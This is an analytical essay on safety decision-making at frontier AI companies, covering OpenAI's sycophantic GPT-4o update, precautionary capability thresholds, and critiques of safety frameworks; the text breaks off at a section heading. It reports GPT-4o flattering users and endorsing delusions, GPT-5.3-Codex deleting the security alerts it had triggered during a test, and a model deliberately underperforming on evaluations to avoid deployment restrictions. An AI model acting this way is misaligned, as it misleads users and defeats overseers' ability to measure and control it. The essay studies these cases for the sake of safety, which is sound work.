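As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a field study from inside a frontier AI company's safety team. The nearest substitutes are these studies of product developers, red teamers elsewhere and the wider AI safety community.

Access is one obvious obstacle, and the field's habits are another. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that only about 1% studied people, while almost 94% relied on automated measurements. Its count would miss a study in a management journal, but it indicates what safety researchers normally accept as evidence. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research on people less and worked across disciplines less often. Lack of time, money and participants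 held back many of the others. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry.

Expert surveys also include few company employees. Of the 272 specialists who ranked AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nine worked at a frontier company.

Researchers without access to a company can study what it publishes, but documents are a poor guide to daily work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for having "a strong risk culture" because the company states in its framework that it embeds risk-aware practices in its engineers' daily work. In a field study, researchers would ask the engineers whether they agree. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) makes a similar complaint about testing. The major companies readily discuss the harmful content their models can produce, but they seldom explain how they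 decide what counts as harmful or whether their teams are the right people to judge.

Such a study would be feasible. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a company's own AI Governance Officer ran a workshop with eight colleagues and published the results with an independent researcher. The company checked the manuscript for confidential information and had no say over the findings, even unflattering ones. Frontier companies have more secrets to protect, but they could offer similar terms. An outsider would be a better choice than a colleague to run the study, though, because staff may speak less freely to someone whose approval they will need at the next review.

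## GPT-4o in April 2025: testers' doubts against good test results

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulses. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users even when that makes its answers less accurate or useful. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Some of its testers had sensed before the release that something was wrong.

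The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post-mortem published on 2 May 2025. In it, OpenAI admits that it had a warning and made the wrong call, but does not name the people who made the decision or quote what the testers wrote. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, while OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

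### What the update changed

Late in training, a model writes answers, the training system scores them, and the model shifts towards whatever scores well. OpenAI calls the sources of these scores reward signals and combines several, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

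OpenAI thought this signal and other changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The system prompt, hidden instructions the model receives with every conversation, may have contributed too. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker who claimed to have extracted the prompt found the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe".

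### Four kinds of check

OpenAI had a review routine for such updates, with four main parts.

In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts and scored it on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. These evaluations could detect a loss of ability, or bad behaviour that someone had thought to write a test for, but the launch review included no test for sycophancy.

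Experienced model designers tested the new version hands-on by talking to it, which staff called "vibe checks". They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which includes not being sycophantic. These testers could notice faults that no test covered, but their impressions were hard to compare from one version to the next. A few specialists also could not reproduce the ways 500 million people a week used ChatGPT.

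OpenAI's safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime, but also covered answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It checked for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier. A model that flattered a well-meaning user could pass all of these tests.

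Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures could show that people disliked a version, but not whether they liked one because it helped them or because it praised them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one candidate, known inside the company as HH, stood out in these tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

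OpenAI lists hands-on testing before A/B tests when it describes its routine, but according to the newspaper, the vibe check on HH came after the A/B tests. If the newspaper has the order right, the testers were raising doubts about a version that had already won those tests.

### What the testers noticed

OpenAI says some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. It also says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. In Weick's terms, the testers had a cue and fitted it to the frame "tone and style", which made it easy to discount. OpenAI meant its updates to change GPT-4o's personality, so a change in tone was expected, and whether the change was good could seem a matter of taste. If the testers had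 called the behaviour sycophancy, colleagues could have pointed to a written rule against it.

A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss sycophancy. These accounts seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged it. Perhaps the team named the problem in chat but never put it in the formal test results, in which case the failure was in not escalating it. Or the employees, speaking months later, may have described their unease more precisely than they had at the time. The Slack messages would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI has not published them.

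Other parts of the company had cues too. In March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. The team that investigated misuse was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also run a month-long study of 981 users. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This was a reason to doubt that a higher return rate was good news, though it did not prove that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. OpenAI concedes that it had not made its research on emotional reliance part of the launch review. It is unclear whether the people who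 judged HH knew of the emails or the study.

### Why OpenAI went with the numbers

OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This framing makes launching the default and requires the doubters to make the case against it. Thiokol's engineers faced the same reversal of the burden of proof on the evening before *Challenger* flew. The testers had little evidence beyond a feeling that the model was off, which was harder for a colleague to check or pass on accurately to an executive than a preference score.

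Training on user approval had also worked well for OpenAI. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025), reports that the company had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Daily use rose so much that one person who worked on the model called it a "'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers, encouraged by its success with users, kept using them.

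The favourable results were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on thumbs-up ratings. This training should raise the score whether users are approving of help or of flattery, so a good A/B result could not resolve the testers' doubt. Nor could the offline evaluations, because none of them measured sycophancy. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a developer's commentary on the post-mortem, says the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is fair, but the test results did not really contradict the testers, because nobody had measured what they were worried about.

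OpenAI could have measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to two public sets of test questions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI staff were already working on their own test but had not finished it. Georgetown Law also asks who authorised the release, which OpenAI has not disclosed in its published accounts.

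### Release and rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Another said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

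By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about a day. The behavior that testers had struggled to describe was now called sycophancy, and anyone with an account could produce examples. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out that week and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company did not mention the testers until the longer post-mortem.

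The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. GG was sycophantic too. Altman had complained on social media that "the last couple of" updates were annoyingly sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG could show only how much worse HH was. Any earlier sycophancy was now part of the standard for judging the next version, which is how the normalisation of deviance usually starts.

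### Did the changes last?

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to block launches over deception, made-up facts, or problems with reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the review, give hands-on testing more weight, try an optional "alpha" phase with volunteer users, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

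OpenAI later reported sycophancy tests in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same method produced the training and test scores, the model may partly have learnt to satisfy the grader, much as GPT-4o had learnt to please its users.

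OpenAI's tests still lagged behind the risks it knew about. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from October, introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who show signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI ran them retrospectively on the version of GPT-5 it had launched in mid-August, which scored 0.507 out of 1 on the first test and 0.273 on the second. An update of 3 October scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI had built the tests around cases its models handled badly, so the low scores do not describe ordinary conversations. The tests came too late for the August launch, although OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance as a danger of sycophancy more than three months before that launch.

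With GPT-5.1, in November 2025, OpenAI made both tests part of its review before release. It launched the faster version of that model despite a slight decline on the mental-health test compared with October. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it added simulated conversations with many turns. Offline and live tests gave different results, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate the disparity. It made the same promise for GPT-5.5 Instant in May. These may all have been reasonable decisions, but they show that OpenAI weighs a bad score on one of the new tests against other evidence and does not automatically stop a launch. Outsiders can hardly judge how well it does this, because OpenAI discloses very little about what its internal tests contain, as Willison complained of the GPT-5.1 report.

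There is much less evidence about whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block a launch over qualitative signals. It does not appear to have described any case of testers' unease alone stopping a release, though a blocked update would have no system card for outsiders to read. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026, the reported reason was the model's behaviour in internal tests. In December 2025, according to the article that Low reposted, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, but the article does not say that the employees were concerned about safety. It also quotes a memo in which Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI says it has adjusted its training so that such signals do not have too much influence.

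### What a tester's flag is worth

OpenAI's post-mortem describes one warning from testers that turned out to be right. That alone does not show that OpenAI should have listened to them, or that any company should hold a release when its testers feel uneasy. To know how much weight to give the next warning, we would also need to know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that prove harmless. OpenAI does not appear to have published that figure. It may be high, because people who know the old version well are likely to find any new personality a little odd.

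As an invented example, suppose a company prepares 100 updates, 10 of which have a serious flaw, and its testers flag 8 of those 10. How useful a flag is then depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of the 90 harmless updates that testers also flag.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless updates flagged | All updates flagged | Chance that a flagged update is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 17 | 47% |
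| 30% | 27 | 35 | 23% |
| 60% | 54 | 62 | 13% |

Before anyone tests an update, the chance that it is flawed is 10%. That chance rises to nearly 50% if testers who seldom raise false alarms flag it, but hardly changes if the testers flagging it object to most updates, even though both groups catch just as many of the flawed ones.

Whether to block an update also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose delaying a harmless update does 1 unit of harm and releasing a flawed one does 5. Blocking every flagged update prevents 8 flawed releases, which avoids 40 units of harm. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the needless delays do 9 units of harm, so the rule is clearly worth having. At 60%, they do 54 units, and the rule does more harm than good. But if a flawed release does 20 units of harm, the rule avoids 160 units and is worth having even at the 60% rate.

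The GPT-4o case suggests that a flawed release can have serious consequences, because a model is harder to withdraw once people are attached to it. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. It retired the model on 13 February 2026, partly because officials had found its potential for harm difficult to contain, as they said in internal meetings, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished in To Vima.

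Good A/B results should reassure a company only if flawed updates are less likely than harmless ones to get them. If 90% of both harmless and flattering updates do well with users, a good result leaves a flagged update's chance of being flawed unchanged at, say, 47%. Flattering updates may well do better than harmless ones, in which case a good result should make the company slightly more worried.

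A company can also investigate a flag before deciding whether to block the update. In April 2025 that could have meant spending a few days writing prompts that invite flattery and comparing HH's answers with those of older versions. If each investigation counts as a loss of 0.2 units, investigating all 62 flags in the worst row of the table adds a loss of about 12. Finding only half of the flawed updates would prevent a loss of 20. Investigations would also help the company estimate its testers' false-alarm rate. If it simply blocked every flagged update, it would never find out which ones were harmless.

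## Dangers that could not be ruled out: Anthropic and OpenAI apply their thresholds

When OpenAI reviewed the flattering GPT-4o update, it had no written limit for sycophancy, and uneasy testers had to make the case for holding the update back. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both written capability thresholds in advance. Since May 2025, both have also applied their stronger safeguards to models they had not shown to be over a threshold, a practice called precautionary classification. This reverses the burden of proof, so staff who want lighter safeguards have to show that the model is not dangerous.

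### How a threshold becomes a verdict

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It released all its models under ASL-2 until May 2025, when it launched a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make it work. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the threshold relevant to Opus 4. A model needs ASL-3 if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has other thresholds, including one for automating AI research.

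Nobody can test a sentence like that directly, so staff begin with a threat model, a description of who might do the harm and where they would need help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, describes a threat model that concentrates on biological weapons that could cause a pandemic. Anthropic imagined someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who needs help through a long series of difficult steps, any of which could fail. It measured success against what such a person could have done with the tools available in 2023.

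Evaluators then choose tests to stand in for those steps. Most are rule-out tests, in which a poor result indicates that the model lacks an ability it would need to be dangerous. A rule-in test would show that the model has crossed the threshold, but it is much harder to run and usually requires a trial with human participants. The evaluators test several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The final report includes every snapshot's scores, so that a weak result from one does not hide a strong result from another. Outside biosecurity specialists also question the model and give their opinion.

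The Frontier Red Team runs the evaluations and writes up the findings. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises the write-up. Both documents go to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who decide on the safety level. The scores also go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

The outcome often depends on what the company does when the evidence is unclear. Under the policy Anthropic followed in 2025, it had to apply the higher standard to any model it had not found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold (Anthropic, *Activating ASL3 protections*). It rewrote the policy in February 2026.

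### The biology tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published a level of concern for most of its ASL-3 biology tests. The results pointed in different directions.

| Test | Level of concern | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| People draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model | Up to 2.8 times the score without the model is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
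| The model carries out two long virology tasks, with five attempts at each | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions that include images | The average expert score, 22.1% | Above it, but so was the previous model |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on at least 27 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that would assemble into a virus and also get past suppliers' screening | Doing both for at least one pathogen | Never both |
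| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The planning trial was the closest to a real attempt. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. All of them made critical errors.

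The ratio of 2.53 was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That was reasonable because the groups were so small. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points, and if the people without Opus 4 had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have exceeded 2.8 even with no change in the other group's score. The trial was still more direct evidence than other companies had. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

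Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned Opus 4 for three days. They found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but that its mistakes would still have stopped many people from succeeding. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. This was an impression, like the GPT-4o testers' unease, but at Anthropic it could matter just by making it harder to rule out danger confidently.

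Anthropic also reported that experts disagreed about how far a lack of hands-on laboratory skill would hold a novice back, and that it was unsure how much a better plan on paper would improve the chance of success in practice. It could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and released it under ASL-3 as a provisional measure. It ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level, whose threat model concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes.

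Anthropic's decision to release Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 is harder to reconcile with the published limits. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, above the 50% that would have ruled the danger out and in the range where Anthropic requires further evaluation. Anthropic described these scores as below the rule-in level. It also had other grounds for the decision. Deloitte considered the model similar to its predecessor, and the planning trial gave a ratio of only 1.70. However, Anthropic had run that trial on an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable. The limits left less open to dispute, but people still had to judge how much each result counted.

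### A decision made before the results

Soon after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of these models, Anthropic had decided to use ASL-3 for its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required and expected to need practice with them.

The decision therefore did not have to rest on the test results alone. The early start may also have made the staff more candid. In Weick's account of Bhopal, people tended to see the problems they thought they could act on. A team can admit a doubt more easily when its safeguards are ready, because it would not then have to stop the launch. Anthropic calls its choice precautionary, but its policy did not allow a release under ASL-2 unless the company could show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold.

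The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions and to require moderately more computing. It could exempt vetted customers from some blocking. It also offered rewards to outsiders who found a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the safeguards. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its secure systems. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

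### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small steps

OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way.

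The test results alone would hardly have prompted a new classification. The agent did no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting. It scored highest of the models OpenAI compared at correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but still below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found it about as capable as OpenAI's earlier model o3, except on tasks that required searching and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5.

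Some of the low scores were also hard to interpret. The product apparently changed during SecureBio's testing, and the agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of researching at length. It then scored below o3 on two sets of questions. Anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the agent knew less biology than o3.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise concludes that the agent performed much like o3. OpenAI acted because its earlier models had already been on the edge of High. The company argued that each recent improvement looked minor, but that together such steps could take a model across the threshold. Comparing the total of the steps with a fixed line directly counters the normalisation of deviance seen at NASA, where engineers judged new O-ring damage against damage they had already accepted.

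*Risky Business*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, praises the decision to classify without definitive evidence as a practice other developers should copy. The LessWrong post points out that after this decision OpenAI could no longer argue that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, so its argument relied on the safeguards working.

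When other people repeat a precautionary label, they easily lose the doubt behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) told readers the classification meant that the model can give novices meaningful help, when OpenAI had claimed only that it might. OpenAI repeated the caveat in its *GPT-5* system card in August, when it gave the thinking version of GPT-5 the same label. By February 2026, it said simply that it treated its recent models as High in biology.

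### High and Critical in cybersecurity

In the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, OpenAI judged its coding model to be below the High threshold in cybersecurity but expected models to cross that threshold soon. It released the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company reached this verdict. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. The model could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of serious software flaws. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a passing mark,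 which it called a canary threshold.

OpenAI called good results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be High. A model that fails one presumably lacks something it would need to be High, but one that passes all three may still fall short because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for example, have no defenders trying to stop the attack. Passing the tests could not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but it removed OpenAI's reason for saying that it was not.

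On two of the tests, the new model was about level with GPT-5.2-Codex. It did much better on the Cyber Range, a set of 15 attacks on simulated networks, where it succeeded in 12 and its predecessor in eight. An attack counted if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. In two cases it first succeeded in a way the testers had not planned, by finding secrets in the test's own logging system. In one of them, it used a key from a log to delete the security alerts it had set off. OpenAI repaired the fault in the test but also treated the unplanned successes as evidence of realistic skill.

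Outside results were less alarming. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one demanding set of multi-stage attacks. On three other groups of challenges, it did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, though Irregular used different software for some of the comparison runs. OpenAI could have cited these results to avoid the High label, but it applied the label anyway. Its Safety Advisory Group judged the proposed safeguards sufficient. They included monitoring for high-risk use and an identity check for people who often wanted the more dangerous functions. A month later, OpenAI extended its High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

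Critical, the level above High, has a much higher threshold. In its original framework, from December 2023, OpenAI reserved Critical for abilities such as exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in any software project.

At either level, a company can tighten its controls while it is still unsure whether a model is capable enough to cross the threshold. A firm finding that it is would still narrow the dispute to whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model, because sceptics could no longer argue that it is not that capable.

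### When a doubt is enough to act on

All these decisions fit a simple comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model really has the dangerous ability, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including engineering time, extra computing and refusals of legitimate requests. Applying them is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

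or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *C* divided by *H*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safeguards would prevent 400 units of harm if the model is dangerous, but have drawbacks equal to 20 units whether or not it is. The safeguards are worth having if the probability of danger is above 5%. Three colleagues have read the same test results but interpret them differently.

| Colleague's view | Probability of danger | Expected harm prevented | If safeguards cost 20 | If safeguards cost 200 |
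|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably a weak test | 8% | 32 | Apply | Do not apply |
| Could be either | 30% | 120 | Apply | Do not apply |
| Probably dangerous | 70% | 280 | Apply | Apply |

At a cost of 20, all three support the safeguards, and the launch review can finish without settling who is right about the biology. The sceptic only has to accept that the chance the model is dangerous is above 5%. A provisional label makes this easier to accept because the company can revisit it. Being able to agree on safeguards despite such disagreements is useful in an organisation where an evaluator, a security engineer and an executive may fit the same result to different frames.

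If the cost is 200, perhaps because the safeguards do not exist yet and the launch would have to wait months for them, the probability has to exceed 50%. The colleagues then argue about the facts again, and the sceptic has a strong reason to find fault with the test. Building safeguards early, as Anthropic did, reduces the delay and also makes agreement more likely.

The comparison is less helpful when the possible harm is enormous. If *H* stands for a pandemic that kills millions, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any safeguard, so the formula hardly ever supports releasing a model without one. People can disagree about *H* and *C*, or adjust them to get the answer they want. Precaution also makes learning harder, because if nobody misuses a protected model, staff cannot easily tell whether the safeguards worked or were never needed.

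### Vague lines and interested judges

Critics have good reason to call the thresholds vague, because much depends on how staff interpret words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully". Even numbers such as 2.8 come from Anthropic's own threat analysis, and the company concedes that written plans are a much weaker test than a real attempt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, questions in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether Anthropic's evaluations support its ASL-3 decision. It found that most of the published multiple-choice tests in this area had quickly become saturated, meaning that models score so highly that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI did not count the virology questions with images as saturated, but Anthropic did, because its previous model had already beaten the experts.

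Precautionary classification partly addresses the vagueness of "significantly". If a company applies safeguards when in doubt, the vagueness mostly leads to extra protection, but it is dangerous if the company releases when in doubt. Precaution also works only if staff admit their doubt, and the Sonnet 4 scores show how much room they have to decide they have none.

A more serious problem is that the company that chooses the threshold, designs most of the tests and makes the decision also earns money from the release. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from around the Opus 4 launch, points out that these policies were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier models.

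Both companies bring in outsiders. Deloitte and SecureBio helped design or grade the biology tests. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration. To protect secrets, the agency shares only general results, so Anthropic's staff have to accept its judgement without being able to inspect the evidence. Anthropic also had METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review a pilot report on whether Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. It published that review along with one by its own stress-testing team (Anthropic, 2025).

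Outsiders can embarrass a company that ignores them, but under these procedures they only advise, and the chief executive still signs off. The precautionary decisions are some evidence of good faith, since both companies accepted drawbacks based on mixed results, but they are weak evidence of how the companies judge when caution would have serious drawbacks. An independent review of borderline models that they cleared, such as Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.2-Codex, would be more informative.

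### How sure is "cannot rule out"?

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be disastrous by default, published a broader criticism, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews the frameworks of five companies. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it in their own names, not for MIRI as a whole.

Their main complaint about testing is that an evaluation can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Better prompting, new tools or further training may reveal more later, and a capable model may deliberately do badly. A company that treats a low score as the limit of a model's ability will miss some dangers. They found that no framework dealt adequately with such misses. They also object that the companies list the risks they can foresee without estimating the total risk, including from dangers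 nobody has thought of. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. In the petroleum industry, by contrast, investigators look for risks that the organisation has not recorded, including those that someone in it already knew about.

Collman and colleagues want each company to publish an estimate of the total risk it is creating, how reliable its safeguards are, how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing a danger, and how much remaining risk it considers tolerable. They also want it to explain how it arrived at the numbers.

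Some of this criticism is out of date or too harsh. The critics reviewed OpenAI's December 2023 framework, which the company has since replaced. In the ChatGPT agent report, OpenAI states that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do. It also counts refusals as successes when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a cautious model does not look less able than it is. Both companies also expressed the kind of uncertainty the critics found missing when they wrote that they could not rule out a danger.

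The main criticism still holds despite these replies. In the Opus 4 report, Anthropic wrote that when a model misses the target on a rule-out test, the company can "confidently determine" that the model lacks the ability. But when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it found that the model sometimes did badly on purpose on questions about subjects such as biology or chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo rated deceptive behaviour as rare overall, but a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model may have underperformed on purpose.

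Collman and colleagues also ask what a company means by "cannot rule out". Nobody could literally rule out the danger for Sonnet 4 or any other capable model, so the phrase must refer to some level of probability, which a company could state. One objection is that this number would be a guess and might look more scientific than it is. Collman and colleagues answer that engineers in mature industries publish such guesses and revise them. The worked example above supports them, because people whose estimates range from 8% to 70% can agree to act, but only if they know that the limit is 5%. If each of them has a different limit in mind, they may all say "we cannot rule it out" and mean different things.

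### Checking that the people who decide understand

Even a good estimate is of limited use if the person who signs off on it does not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check for that understanding. They start from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the past, people who wrote a good safety case usually came to understand the system in the process. Barrett and colleagues think this can no longer be assumed, because companies work under time pressure and AI can now write coherent-looking documents that no one has thought through.

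Under their method, a decision-maker has to understand the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company has framed the decision that way. For Opus 4, the last of these might mean asking why the options were two sets of safeguards and did not include waiting for more tests.

The team first writes an "Understanding Basis" to show that the safety argument is coherent and based on evidence. They also show that it agrees with outside sources, or explain why it doesn't. They then list the argument's simplifications and defend each one as true enough for the decision. Anthropic's use of a two-day writing exercise to represent months of work on a weapon would clearly belong on this list.

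The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which they claim that their own understanding is sufficient for this decision. They have to support the claim by showing that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also record what they do not understand and whether it matters. The method also allows for recording unease, as a prompt to look for a flaw in the argument. Under this method, a tester who thought that GPT-4o felt slightly off could have recorded this, and a reviewer would have had to respond.

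Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. In the first, a fictional robotics company was deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work near people, and the danger was that the agent might secretly pursue its own goals. For the second, the researchers chose the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the uncertainty and the stakes are much higher. The researchers report that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument as they went.

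However, they played the roles themselves and have not yet given the proposed tests to anyone who has to make such a decision. An executive facing a launch date might rehearse the answers or have an AI system draft the statement. The method also takes time, which hurried companies lack. An executive who passed every test would still not have known whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though they could have explained which results left the question open and what further evidence might settle it.

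## Judging whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's biology tests on Claude Opus 4 gave mixed results, but a low score could still count as evidence that a model was safe. In less than a year, models were passing most of the company's tests of whether they could do AI research, so those tests could no longer provide such evidence. Staff still had to judge each new model, so they began to rely on asking one another, and later had Claude rate how much of the company's research it was doing.

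The threshold exists because an AI that can do AI research helps build its successor, which can then do more of the research on the model after that. When AI does this with little or no human help, people in the field call it recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez points out that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts work on the next one. In early 2026, Anthropic mainly asked its staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. By August, the dispute was over whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research progress.

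### Tests that the models came to pass

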